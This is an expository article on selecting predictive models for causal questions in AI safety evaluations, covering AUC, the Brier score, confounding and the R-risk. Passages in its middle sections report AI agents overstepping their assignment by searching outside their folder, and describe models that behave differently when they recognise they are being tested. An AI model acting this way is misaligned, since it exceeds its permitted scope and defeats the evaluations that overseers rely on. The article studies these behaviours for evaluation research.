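# Do AUC and Brier score pick the right model when an AI safety evaluation asks a causal question?

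## What predictive scores measure and what a causal question asks

AI safety evaluations test how an AI system behaves, such as how often it helps with a dangerous request or how much it adds to what a person could do alone. Much of this testing relies on other machine-learned models, which predict which prompts will lead to harm, grade the answers, or detect a concept in the tested system's internal activations. Evaluators usually choose among candidate models by a predictive score such as accuracy, AUC or the Brier score. But the evaluation is often meant to answer a causal question, such as what will change if a developer switches a safeguard on, and the best predictor may not be the best model for answering it.

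Suppose an evaluator has a log of conversations, half of which ran with a safety filter (the mitigation), and the log records which ones ended in harm. The evaluator also has two models that predict harm. Model A has an AUC of 0.60 and a Brier score of 0.23, and Model B has an AUC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.24. A higher AUC and a lower Brier score are better, so Model A is better on both. But the evaluator has to report how much harm the filter prevents, and these four scores aren't enough to tell which model to use for that. *Reflection on modern methods*, an article on regression models in epidemiology, makes the general point that predicting an outcome and estimating a change in it are different purposes, and a method tuned for one need not be the best for the other.

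### AUC, calibration and the Brier score

AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly drawn positive case (here a harmful conversation) than to a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 among 894 women, and dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave that AUC unchanged, even though women at extreme risk would then be advised against major surgery.

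AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, while an effect is a difference between their levels, so a change that preserves the order can still change the effect. Suppose a model puts the probability of harm at 0.5 without the filter and 0.3 with it. The implied effect is −0.20. Squaring every probability changes the effect to −0.16, and dividing every probability by 100 changes it to −0.002, both with the same AUC as the original.

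AUC also depends on which pairs of cases it compares. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examines this for AI agents that state their confidence as they work. Its pooled AUC compares every step of successful attempts with every step of failed ones, so a good value may only reflect higher confidence on easy tasks. Its within-task AUC compares successes and failures at the same task, which removes the effect of task difficulty. A stricter version also compares only steps with the same number. A model can have a good pooled AUC and still show no ability to predict failure on this strictest version.

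Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate. ADNEX did not meet even this level, since there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Weak calibration also requires that predictions be, on average, neither too extreme nor too close to the overall rate. Moderate calibration requires agreement at every predicted value, so that, for example, 30% of the cases with a prediction of 0.3 have the outcome. Strong calibration requires this for every combination of the inputs, which they consider practically unachievable. Model B gives every conversation a probability of 0.4, and 40% of the conversations end in harm, so it is moderately calibrated even though it cannot distinguish any conversation from another.

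The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Let the true probability of harm be p and the prediction q. The outcome is 1 with probability p, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is noise that no forecaster with the same inputs can remove. The second is the squared distance from the true probability, which is zero only when q equals p. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, as is log-loss, the usual training objective for classifiers. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected score of every such rule in the same way, into a divergence from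 the true probability and a term that does not depend on the model. AUC is only semi-proper, because the true probabilities achieve the best expected AUC but so does every order-preserving transformation of them.

The noise term makes Brier scores hard to compare across datasets. A model that predicts the base rate for every case scores 0.25 when half the cases are harmful and 0.0099 when 1% are. Within one dataset, the noise is the same for every model, so a lower score means the predictions are closer to the true probabilities.

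The Brier score is a better guide to probability levels than AUC, but it squares the errors and so loses their sign. A model whose predictions are 0.1 too high both with and without the filter gets the filter's effect exactly right. A model whose predictions are 0.1 too high with the filter and 0.1 too low without it gets the effect wrong by 0.2. These errors add 0.01 to the Brier score of each model.

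### Potential outcomes

Statisticians state causal questions in terms of potential outcomes. Each case has an outcome Y(1) that would occur with the treatment and an outcome Y(0) that would occur without it. A treatment is any intervention, such as a drug or a safety filter. The effect for one case is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each case either gets the treatment or does not. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a table with two columns of outcomes, in which the data fill exactly half the cells.

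Researchers therefore estimate average effects. The average treatment effect (ATE) is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean difference over all cases. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE), written τ(x), is the same mean among cases that share characteristics x. Either can be the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, as distinct from the method used and the resulting number.

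A recorded outcome can differ from a potential outcome, though the two are easy to confuse. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives the example of child-welfare screening, where an agency wants to know how a child would fare if it did nothing (E[Y(0) | X]). But the children it screened in received investigations and services, and their recorded outcomes reflect that help. A model trained on these records therefore predicts outcomes under the agency's past practices. Even if those predictions were perfect, the model could misjudge the risk to a child if the agency did nothing.

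Under certain conditions, data can substitute for the missing half of the table. A causal quantity is *identified* if the data determine it under such conditions. We write A for the treatment and X for the recorded characteristics.

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the treatment the case received, and that treatment is one well-defined thing. A filter that its developer rewrites halfway through the log is two treatments under one name. The textbook adds that one case's treatment must not alter another's outcome, which agents with a shared memory could easily violate.
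- No hidden confounding: among cases with the same X, who gets the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome, and every one that matters has to be in X.
- Overlap: every kind of case has a real chance of being treated and of being untreated. If the filter always runs on requests about chemistry, the log holds no information on what happens to such requests without it.

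Under these conditions, E[Y(a) | X = x] equals E[Y | X = x, A = a]. The left side is causal, while the right side is an ordinary prediction problem. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2025) uses this equality to estimate effects by fitting a model of the outcome, predicting each case with and without the treatment, and subtracting one prediction from the other. The equality is also the best argument for taking predictive scores seriously in causal work. An earlier version of the study, *How to select predictive models for causal inference?* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2023), shows that a model equal to the true outcome function also has no error in the conditional effect. Problems arise because all models are imperfect and because the conditions can fail.

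### Causal questions in AI evaluation

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies this notation to language models. X is the prompt or other context, A is a choice about the system, and Y is an outcome such as a safety metric or a preference rating. The estimand is E[Y(a) − Y(a′)], the average difference in outcome between two choices over the same prompts. The paper's running example is a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer each query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model's average in the log falls, and a plain comparison may make it look worse than the smaller one. To measure the effect of swapping one model for the other, the developer needs the average each would reach if it answered every query.

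The effect of a mitigation has the same form. *RAIL Guard* (2026) ran agents with no guardrail and with several types of guardrail, and compared how often they acted unsafely. The effects varied by model, so they are conditional effects with the model as the characteristic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an unsafe rate of 2.4% with a guardrail that checked only text and 6.8% with one that checked actions before they ran. No single type of guardrail was best for every model. The share of tasks completed stayed between 70% and 71% throughout, so the guardrails had almost no effect on that outcome.

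A third estimand is the effect of the test itself. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than it would in deployment because someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier experiments that manipulated test awareness through the activations shifted safety-relevant behaviour, by amounts and in directions that differed between models. To study one part of this effect, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took real coding tasks from the institute's own use of an AI agent and reran them inside the evaluation environment. Because this keeps the task roughly constant, any remaining difference in how well models recognise the test would point to the environment.

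Detecting that a model registers a test does not show what effect this has. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a direction in each model's activations to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer for all six models they studied. But the reading along that direction for a given prompt barely correlated with whether the model remarked on being tested (below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer). Adding the direction to the activations increased such remarks by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, an effect that the correlation would have predicted poorly.

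The fourth estimand is the effect on people of having access to an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines an AI evaluation trial as one that randomises whether participants have this access and measures its causal effect. A benchmark, by contrast, grades the model's own output against a fixed test set. The effect on people is usually called "uplift", meaning how much better they perform a task with the system than without it, but the paper reports that the word is also used for several other things, including changes in model performance between versions. It also criticises the term for presupposing improvement, since a treatment effect can be null or negative.

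### Two worlds with the same scores

In the evaluator's log, harm occurred in 30% of the conversations with the filter and in 50% of those without it. Model A predicts these rates, 0.3 and 0.5, while Model B predicts 0.4 for every conversation. Two different worlds could have produced this log.

In the first, the filter ran on a random half of the conversations and lowered the risk from 0.5 to 0.3, an average effect of −0.20.

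In the second it does nothing. What differs is the prompts. Severe prompts end in harm with probability 0.8 and mild ones with probability 0.2, filter or no filter, and the log does not record severity. Severe prompts make up one sixth of the conversations with the filter and one half of those without, perhaps because the developer tried it first on a product with harmless users. The rates follow:

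with the filter: 1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 0.30
without it: 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.50

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, both worlds | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Brier score, both worlds | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Effect the model implies | −0.20 | 0 |
| Error if the filter works | 0 | 0.20 |
| Error if the filter does nothing | 0.20 | 0 |

Model A is the right choice in the first world, but in the second the correct model is the one that gives every conversation the same prediction. Held-out data cannot distinguish the two worlds, because fresh conversations from the same source have the same joint distribution of filter and harm in both. A test set of any size therefore yields the same scores. Any other score computed from the log has the same limitation, because it depends only on that joint distribution.

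Two changes to the data would help. If the log recorded severity, a model could use it. In the second world, the model's Brier score would then drop to 0.16, and prompts of the same severity would have the same harm rate with and without the filter. If the developer assigned the filter at random, severe prompts in the second world would make up a third of the filtered group and a third of the unfiltered group, and both groups would have a harm rate of 40%.

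The same pattern occurs in real data. The textbook describes a study of kidney stones in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%. Yet surgery did better both for small stones, 93% against 87%, and for large ones, 73% against 69%. Its overall rate was lower because surgeons had operated on 77% of the large stones and only 24% of the small ones. Stone size corresponds to severity, and Frauen and colleagues' router assigns models the way those surgeons assigned treatments.

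The textbook uses the E-value to measure how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the observed difference if the filter had no effect. The formula is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), where RR is the observed risk ratio. In the evaluator's log, RR is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, so the E-value is 2.72. The confounder's link with the treatment or its link with the outcome must therefore reach a risk ratio of at least 2.72. In the second world, the ratios are 3 and 4. The textbook's data on smoking and lung cancer give an E-value of about 21. A hidden cause that strong is hard to imagine, but a threefold difference in severe prompts between two products is plausible.

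AI evaluation already has observational studies of this kind. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed 200 agents built on nine models through 18 tasks each, as epidemiologists follow a cohort of patients. Some agents opened files that the task did not need. After adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, these agents had 1.96 times the odds of later overstepping their assignment, for instance by searching outside their folder, compared with agents that had not opened such files (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If the link is causal, stopping agents from opening unneeded files would prevent about a quarter of the later oversteps. Jiang and Colditz leave this conditional because nobody randomised which agents opened unneeded files, and something unmeasured may cause both behaviours. A more accurate predictor of overstepping would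 not settle whether the link is causal.

*Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022), however, shows that hidden confounding can be testable when the same treatment, outcome and characteristics are recorded in several environments, provided the causal mechanisms vary independently between them. An evaluator with logs from a dozen products might therefore detect confounding that a single log would not reveal. The test depends on comparing environments and on the independence assumption, neither of which a held-out AUC provides.

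### Two meanings of tracking

If the effect is identified, the next question is whether a predictive score tracks error in the estimand. In one sense, it does if ranking the candidate models by score gives much the same order as ranking them by their true error on the estimand. Kendall's tau measures this agreement. It is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, and it runs from −1 to 1. At a tau of 0.9, the rankings agree on 95% of pairs, and at 0.6 they agree on 80%.

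The other meaning concerns only the selected model, which is the one with the best score. Its excess error is how much its error on the estimand exceeds the smallest such error among the available candidates.

Kendall's tau and the selected model's excess error can lead to different conclusions about a score. If a score ranks ten models correctly except for swapping the top two, tau is 0.96. But if the best model has half the error of the runner-up, the selected model's error is 100% higher than necessary. Conversely, a score that randomly orders ten nearly identical models has a tau around zero, but the model it selects has almost no excess error. Excess error matters more to an evaluator who will use only one model. The evaluator also needs to consider the absolute error, because a 10% increase in a very small error makes little difference.

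Doutreligne and Varoquaux report both for the mean squared error of the estimated conditional effect, which they could compute because they had simulated the effects. Kendall's tau fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 in two of their collections of datasets as treated and untreated cases grew less alike. In one of these collections, when overlap was good, the model chosen by ordinary prediction error was 10% worse than the best candidate. The model chosen by the R-risk, a score designed for causal use, was 1% worse than the best.

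### The jobs a learned model can do

How well a score tracks the estimand also depends on the model's role in the analysis. An outcome model, such as the evaluator's Model A, predicts the result from a case's characteristics and its treatment. AI evaluation uses a similar model, called an assessor, to predict whether a given AI system will succeed at a task without running it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) builds an assessor from ratings of what each task demands and scores it by AUC and calibration error. *PredictaBoard* (2025) also compares assessors by AUC, partly because a system that always fails is trivial to predict. One could estimate the effect of swapping one system for another by subtracting one assessor's predictions from another's, but the errors of both would affect the difference.

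An assignment model predicts which treatment a case received. Its output is the propensity score, which analysts use to reweight or match cases to make the two groups comparable. Doutreligne and Varoquaux chose their assignment model by Brier score. An effect model estimates the conditional effect for each case, using predictions of outcome or treatment only as aids, if at all. Its estimates can't be checked against any observed outcome.

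Other models serve as measuring instruments. *CUAAudit* (2026) uses vision-language models to judge whether a computer-use agent has finished its task, and computes their Brier scores against the benchmark's own labels. An instrument's mistakes become errors in Y, and they distort a comparison when they affect one side more than the other. Frauen and colleagues mention a judge biased toward long answers. Without unbiased human labels to correct that bias, judging more examples only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

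Finally, a model may itself be the treatment, as when a clinic gives its doctors a diagnostic model or a laboratory gives novices a chatbot. Accuracy on a fixed test then describes the treatment, but the treatment's effect also depends on how people use the model and how well they would have done without it.

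## Outcome models: predicting the result well and getting the effect wrong

Hidden confounding in the evaluator's log made it impossible to tell from any score which of two models was right. Outcome models can also fail in a randomised experiment, which has no confounding, because a model's predictions with and without the treatment can both be nearly right while the difference between them is entirely wrong.

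### A good predictor that misses the effect

Suppose half of a developer's test prompts are low-risk and half are high-risk, and the developer switches a mitigation on for a random half of each kind. Low-risk prompts lead to harm in 20% of conversations without the mitigation and in 10% with it. For high-risk prompts, the rates are 90% and 80%. The true effect is therefore −0.10 for each kind of prompt and on average.

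Model P uses only the kind of prompt and predicts the average rate for each, 0.15 or 0.85. Model Q uses only the mitigation and predicts 0.55 without it and 0.45 with it.

| | True harm rate | P predicts | P's error | Q predicts | Q's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, no mitigation | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| Low-risk, mitigation | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 0.45 | +0.35 |
| High-risk, no mitigation | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
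| High-risk, mitigation | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.45 | −0.35 |

Model P has a Brier score of 0.1275 and an AUC of 0.85. Model Q has a Brier score of 0.2475 and an AUC of 0.55, hardly better than giving every conversation a probability of 0.5. P does much better on both scores, but it makes the same prediction with and without the mitigation, so its estimated effect is 0. Q's estimated effect is exactly −0.10.

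More data would not help. P's expected lead in Brier score reaches two standard errors with only about 19 conversations, and each additional conversation makes choosing the wrong model more likely.

Ordinary algorithms can produce Model P. For example, a decision tree limited to one split will split on the kind of prompt, because that lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.1275, whereas splitting on the mitigation lowers it only to 0.2475. Other algorithms that penalise complexity can also drop a small treatment effect.

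### Errors that cancel

Write d₁ for a model's error with the mitigation and d₀ for its error without it, for the same kind of prompt. The estimated effect is then off by d₁ − d₀. When half the cases get the mitigation, the two errors add (d₁² + d₀²)/2 to the Brier score, which is the same as

((d₁ + d₀)/2)² + (d₁ − d₀)²/4.

The first term is the square of the average of the two errors. This average is the shared error, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one prediction from the other. The second term is a quarter of the squared error in the effect. Q's shared error of 0.35 adds 0.1225 to its Brier score, and its error in the effect is zero. P has no shared error, and its error of 0.10 in the effect adds only 0.0025. Noise adds the remaining 0.125 to both scores. The Brier score therefore penalises Q's shared error 49 times as heavily as P's error in the effect, even though only P's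 error makes a model useless for the evaluator's question.

P scores better because the harm rates of the two kinds of prompt differ by 0.70, while the mitigation changes each rate by only 0.10. If we swap these two numbers, the model that uses only the mitigation gets P's Brier score of 0.1275 and AUC of 0.85, and its estimated effect of −0.70 is exactly right. Predictive scores are therefore a better guide when the treatment causes much of the variation in the outcome.

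*Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (Reich, 2026) describes the same failure in development economics. Researchers sometimes use predicted outcomes in a randomised trial because surveying everyone is expensive. For instance, a model may predict people's consumption from their phone records. It can predict well by identifying who lives in a wealthy area, but a cash transfer does not move anyone to a wealthier area, so the transfer will not change the predictions.

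Reich splits a prediction into parts, with separate coefficients for how well the model captures fixed differences between people, changes in the same person over time, and the treatment effect. The trial's estimate is the true effect multiplied by the treatment coefficient. If that coefficient is 0.25, a transfer that raises consumption by 200 appears to raise it by 50. When fixed differences account for most of the variance, ordinary accuracy depends mostly on their coefficient. Fixed differences explained 92% of the variance in the study of Indian rice farmers on which Reich based his settings.

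Reich's simulations show almost no relation between a model's R² (a standard measure of predictive accuracy) and the share of the effect it recovers. This evidence is limited because he varied the coefficients independently of one another. Real models that capture fixed differences well may also tend to capture treatment effects, which would make the relation stronger. However, Reich also cites a randomised trial of cash transfers in Togo in which outcomes predicted from phone records did not show the effect found in the actual outcomes.

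As a remedy, Reich proposes selecting models by how well they track changes over time in people who received no treatment. The analyst regresses the change in a person's prediction on the change in the actual outcome. A model that captures only fixed differences between people gets a slope of zero. The proposal relies on the conjecture that models which respond to ordinary changes also respond to treatments. When Reich drops this assumption, his simulations show no relation between the slope and the recovered effect. AI evaluators can often check a model more directly by running the same prompt with and without the mitigation and comparing the predicted change with the actual one.

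Doutreligne and Varoquaux illustrate a related failure with simulated patients whose treatment lowers mortality mainly for those in poor health. Few of the sickest patients go untreated. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts mortality better than a straight-line model. But its predictions for untreated patients in very poor health are biased towards the outcomes of the many treated ones, so its error differs between the treated and untreated groups. The straight-line model has the wrong shape and a lower R², but it extrapolates better to these patients and estimates the treatment effect more accurately.

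### Reweighting the prediction error

Doutreligne and Varoquaux compare several scores, which they call risks, for selecting an outcome model f(x, a). The *factual risk* is ordinary mean squared error, E[(Y − f(X, A))²], which is the Brier score when the outcome is 0/1. It is called factual because it measures the prediction error only for the treatment each case received.

The *propensity-weighted risk* multiplies each squared error by 1/e(x) if the case received the treatment and by 1/(1 − e(x)) if it did not, where e(x) is the probability of treatment for cases with characteristics x. If one in ten cases with the same characteristics received the treatment, each treated case counts ten times. The weighted risk therefore measures the model's prediction error with and without the treatment over the same full population.

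A low weighted risk does limit the effect error, which is the mean squared error of the estimated conditional effect. Doutreligne and Varoquaux's first proposition is that

effect error ≤ 2 × (weighted risk − noise),

where the noise does not depend on the model. The bound has its source in Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, who used bounds of this kind to train models for effect estimation. It follows from the fact that (d₁ − d₀)² can never exceed 2d₁² + 2d₀².

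The two sides are equal only if the errors with and without treatment have the same size and opposite signs. This is true of Model P. Its weighted risk is 0.255 and the noise is 0.25, so the bound is 0.01, which equals its actual effect error. Model Q has a weighted risk of 0.495, so its bound is 0.49, although its actual effect error is 0. The bound holds for both models but ranks them in the wrong order. Every conversation had the same chance of getting the mitigation, so every weight is 2 and weighting cannot change the ranking in this example.

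A similar bound holds for the unweighted factual risk, but it becomes loose when some kinds of case rarely get one of the treatments. With an even chance of treatment, the effect error can be up to 4 times the model's excess factual risk (the part above the noise). If some cases have only a 5% chance of one of the treatments, the bound rises to 40 times. Such a bound is a reason to train a model to predict well, but it can't show which of two models that predict well has the smaller effect error.

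### The R-risk

The R-risk tests the predicted effect instead of the predicted outcome. It needs two auxiliary models. One predicts the mean outcome m(x) for cases with characteristics x, whatever their treatment, and the other predicts the probability of treatment e(x). Statisticians call these nuisance models because they are not themselves of interest. The outcome can then be written as

Y = m(X) + (A − e(X)) τ(X) + noise,

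where A is 1 for treated cases and 0 for others, and τ(x) is the conditional effect. Robinson used this decomposition in 1988, and *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017) turned it into a loss function for effect estimation. It holds for any outcome distribution, including 0/1 outcomes.

For low-risk prompts in the example, m is 0.15 and e is 0.5. The decomposition gives 0.15 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = 0.10 with the mitigation and 0.15 − 0.5 × (−0.10) = 0.20 without it, which are the true rates.

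To score an outcome model, the analyst takes its predicted effect τ_f(x) = f(x, 1) − f(x, 0) and computes

R-risk = E[((Y − m(X)) − (A − e(X)) τ_f(X))²].

The first bracket is how far the outcome was from what is normal for that kind of case, and the rest is how far the model's effect implies it should have been. Doutreligne and Varoquaux's second proposition is that

R-risk = E[e(X)(1 − e(X)) (τ(X) − τ_f(X))²] + noise.

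The R-risk is therefore the effect error, weighted by kind of case, plus a constant. In a randomised trial where everyone has the same treatment probability, the weight is the same for every case, so with the true m and e and enough data, the R-risk ranks models exactly as the effect error does. In the example, the weight is 0.25 and the constant (the noise) is 0.125. Model P's effect is off by 0.10 everywhere, so its R-risk is 0.25 × 0.10² + 0.125 = 0.1275. Model Q's effect is right, so its R-risk is 0.1250.

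The factual risk equals the R-risk plus the mean squared error of the model's average prediction for each kind of case, where the average is taken over the treatments as they occurred. This extra term is 0.1225 for Q and zero for P, because P's predictions are the true m(x). P is therefore the best possible nuisance model for the mean outcome, although it is useless as an outcome model.

| | Model P | Model Q | True harm rates |
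|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.875 |
| Factual risk (Brier score) | 0.1275 | 0.2475 | 0.1250 |
| R-risk | 0.1275 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |
| Estimated effect | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The R-risk ranks the two models correctly, but the gap between them is only 0.0025. Even with m and e known exactly, the difference between the models' squared residuals for a single conversation has a standard deviation of about 0.0354. It therefore takes (2 × 0.0354/0.0025)², or about 800, conversations for the gap to equal two standard errors. With 100 conversations, the R-risk would still select P about one time in four.

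A nuisance model that predicts accurately reduces the amount of data needed because it removes noise from the comparison. If the evaluator replaced m(x) with a constant 0.5, the expected gap would stay the same because the mitigation is randomised, but the extra variation would raise the number of conversations needed to about 1,600.

In an experiment this simple, the evaluator would not need a model. They could compare harm rates with and without the mitigation within each kind of prompt, and with about 200 conversations the estimated effect would be two standard errors from zero. Outcome models are more useful when there are too many characteristics to compare like with like directly, or when the evaluator wants to know how the effect varies.

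The R-risk can also be the wrong score for the estimand. Suppose a third model predicts an effect of −0.20 for low-risk prompts and 0 for high-risk ones. It is off by 0.10 for every prompt, so its R-risk is 0.1275, the same as P's. But its average effect is exactly right, at −0.10, so an evaluator who wants only the average effect would prefer it to P. The R-risk also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the level of risk. Model Q has the better R-risk, but P is far better at finding the prompts that need attention.

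### Experiments with known effects

Doutreligne and Varoquaux tested the scores on four collections of datasets with simulated effects. They built one of these, Caussim, by generating 1,000 datasets with curved relations between characteristics, treatment and outcome, and with varying overlap. They fitted 120 candidate models to each Caussim dataset, combining ten random sets of curves, six strengths of regularisation (a penalty on complex fits) and two ways of fitting separate regressions to treated and untreated cases. None of the candidates had exactly the right form.

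The other three collections are semi-simulated: the characteristics come from real health records, but a simulation supplied the effect, so the researchers know it. ACIC 2016 uses 4,802 people from a study of infants' developmental disorders, ACIC 2018 uses linked records of births and infant deaths, and Twins uses 11,984 records of twin births. For each of these datasets, Doutreligne and Varoquaux fitted 18 versions of gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence. All 18 took the treatment as an input alongside the others.

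The table gives the selected model's excess error, as a percentage of the best candidate's effect error.

| Collection | Datasets | Candidates | Chosen by factual risk | Chosen by R-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caussim, strong overlap | 1,000 in all | 120 | 10% | 1% |
| ACIC 2016 | 770 | 18 | 1% | 0.1% |
| ACIC 2018 | 432 | 18 | 20% | 1% |
| Twins | 1,000 | 18 | 1% | 0.05% |

The R-risk was better in every collection, but selecting by ordinary prediction error often did little harm. An excess error of 1% would rarely matter to an evaluator, and even a 20% excess in squared error corresponds to a typical error only about 10% larger. Doutreligne and Varoquaux's 2023 preprint plots the 60% quantile of excess error, so about four datasets in ten had a larger excess than these figures.

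These losses are much smaller than the one in the example, where the Brier score selects a model that misses the whole effect. One likely reason is that the candidates in each semi-simulated collection were versions of one algorithm with different settings, so they probably made similar errors. The loss could be much larger in a comparison that included a model with no input for the treatment. But similarity does not fully explain the small losses, because the excess on ACIC 2018 was 20% with the same kind of candidates.

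On average across the collections, the factual risk agreed least with the true ranking of the candidates, and propensity weighting improved the agreement little in most cases. In Caussim with strong overlap, the weighted risk also led to an excess error of 10%. This fits the example, because weighting balances treated and untreated cases but does not remove the shared error.

A score designed for causal use can also do worse than ordinary prediction error. One such score multiplies each outcome by 1/e(x) for treated cases and by −1/(1 − e(x)) for untreated ones, then compares the model's effect with the result. This result is a noisy stand-in for the true effect. Its average is right, but in the example each value is −2, 0 or 2 when the true effect is −0.10. Separating P from Q at two standard errors would take about 3,200 conversations, four times as many as with the R-risk. Selecting models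 by this score led to an excess error of 100% in Caussim with strong overlap.

The main objection to the R-risk is that it relies on estimates of m and e, and errors in those estimates could lead to choosing the wrong model. Doutreligne and Varoquaux tested this in simulations, where the true m and e were known, by comparing scores based on the estimates with scores based on the true values. The results were close when they estimated m and e with a flexible combination of linear models and boosted trees. Fitting m and e on the same data as the candidate models also made no substantial difference, so an evaluator doesn't need to set aside a third dataset.

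### Weak overlap

An outcome model has to predict each case's result under the treatment that case did not receive. When nearly all cases of some kind get the same treatment, the data contain few examples of the alternative, and the factual risk gives them little weight. Suppose a developer runs the mitigation on 95% of high-risk prompts, and a model predicts their harm rate correctly with the mitigation but 0.30 too low without it. The model's estimate of the mitigation's effect on these prompts is then wrong by 0.30, but the error adds only 0.05 × 0.30² = 0.0045 to the Brier score for these prompts.

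Propensity weighting restores the error to its full size by counting each unmitigated conversation 20 times. The score then depends heavily on a few conversations, because only about 50 of 1,000 high-risk prompts would go unmitigated and test the incorrect prediction.

The R-risk avoids such large weights, but it also gives little weight to cases where overlap is weak. Its weight e(1 − e) is 0.25 when half the cases get the treatment and 0.0475 when 95% do, so the error above adds only about 0.0043. At 99% the weight falls to 0.0099. If the mitigation runs on almost every request about chemistry, a model can be badly wrong about its effect on those requests and still have one of the lowest R-risks. This is a reasonable compromise if the evaluator mainly cares about requests that could plausibly be treated or untreated, but it is less suitable for estimating an average over all requests, especially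 if the mitigation matters most for the rare category.

Doutreligne and Varoquaux divided the datasets into thirds by overlap, which they measured by how far the treatment probabilities separated treated from untreated cases. On Caussim and ACIC 2018, Kendall's tau fell from 0.9 in the third with the strongest overlap to 0.6 in the third with the weakest. These figures appear to be for the R-risk, the best of the scores, so even a score that targets the effect becomes much less reliable when overlap is weak. The U-risk, a variant of the R-risk that divides by A − e(x), deteriorated under weak overlap, probably because A − e(x) can be close to zero.

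### When better prediction gives better effects

If the outcome model is perfect, prediction and effect estimation do not conflict. Doutreligne and Varoquaux write in the preprint that all these criteria agree given enough data and flexible enough learners. In the example, a model with the four true harm rates has the best Brier score, the best AUC and the right effect. An evaluator could safely choose by Brier score if this model were among the candidates and there were enough data to detect its small lead over P. Near-perfect models are also safe if overlap is good, because the bound on the effect error then forces that error close to zero when the excess factual risk is close to zero.

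But "near-perfect" is a strict condition when effects are small. With even randomisation, the effect error can be four times the excess Brier score. To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.01 in the example's effect, a tenth of the effect, the Brier score would have to be within 0.000025 of the best possible value. Model P is only 0.0025 above that value and misses the effect completely. The evaluator also doesn't know the best possible value, because the noise is unknown, so they can't tell from a Brier score of 0.1275 alone whether the model is a perfect model of a noisier outcome or has missed the effect.

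Large effects make the condition easier to meet. Doutreligne and Varoquaux varied the ratio of the effect to the variation in the baseline outcome from 0.04 to about 206 in Caussim. In the third of datasets with the highest ratios, above about 17, the propensity-weighted risk did slightly better than the R-risk, although the R-risk did better overall. With effects that large, much of a model's prediction error comes from getting the treatment effect wrong, so a score based on prediction can reflect it.

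Good prediction can also be enough if the model has to predict only one of the two outcomes being compared. In *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2025) analyse a method that hospitals use when a new treatment becomes available before any trial. Researchers fit a model to earlier patients who had the standard treatment. They then predict the outcomes that patients on the new treatment would have had on the standard one, and subtract these predictions from the observed outcomes. The estimand is the average effect among the treated.

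The example is proton therapy for head and neck cancer, which can spare healthy tissue better than conventional photon therapy. The model uses data from 750 patients who had photon therapy between 2007 and 2017 to predict who will have difficulty swallowing six months later. In synthetic data imitating this setting, 25% of 93 proton patients had difficulty swallowing, while the model predicted that 47% would have had it under photon therapy. The estimated effect is −0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to −0.13).

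The same method would also recover the effect using only the information in Model P, the kind of prompt. A model fitted to the conversations without the mitigation would predict harm rates of 0.20 and 0.90 for the two kinds of prompt, or 0.55 on average. The observed harm rate with the mitigation is 0.45, so the difference is exactly −0.10. Over the whole experiment, this model has the same AUC as P, 0.85, and a slightly worse Brier score, 0.1300. P failed because it averaged over conversations with and without the mitigation, which neither score measures.

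For this method, the error in the estimated effect equals the model's average error in predicting what would have happened to the treated cases without treatment. The model therefore needs good mean calibration in that group, which AUC does not directly measure. When the treated group differs from the older patients, the model also needs the characteristics that predict the outcome, so that it can adjust for the difference.

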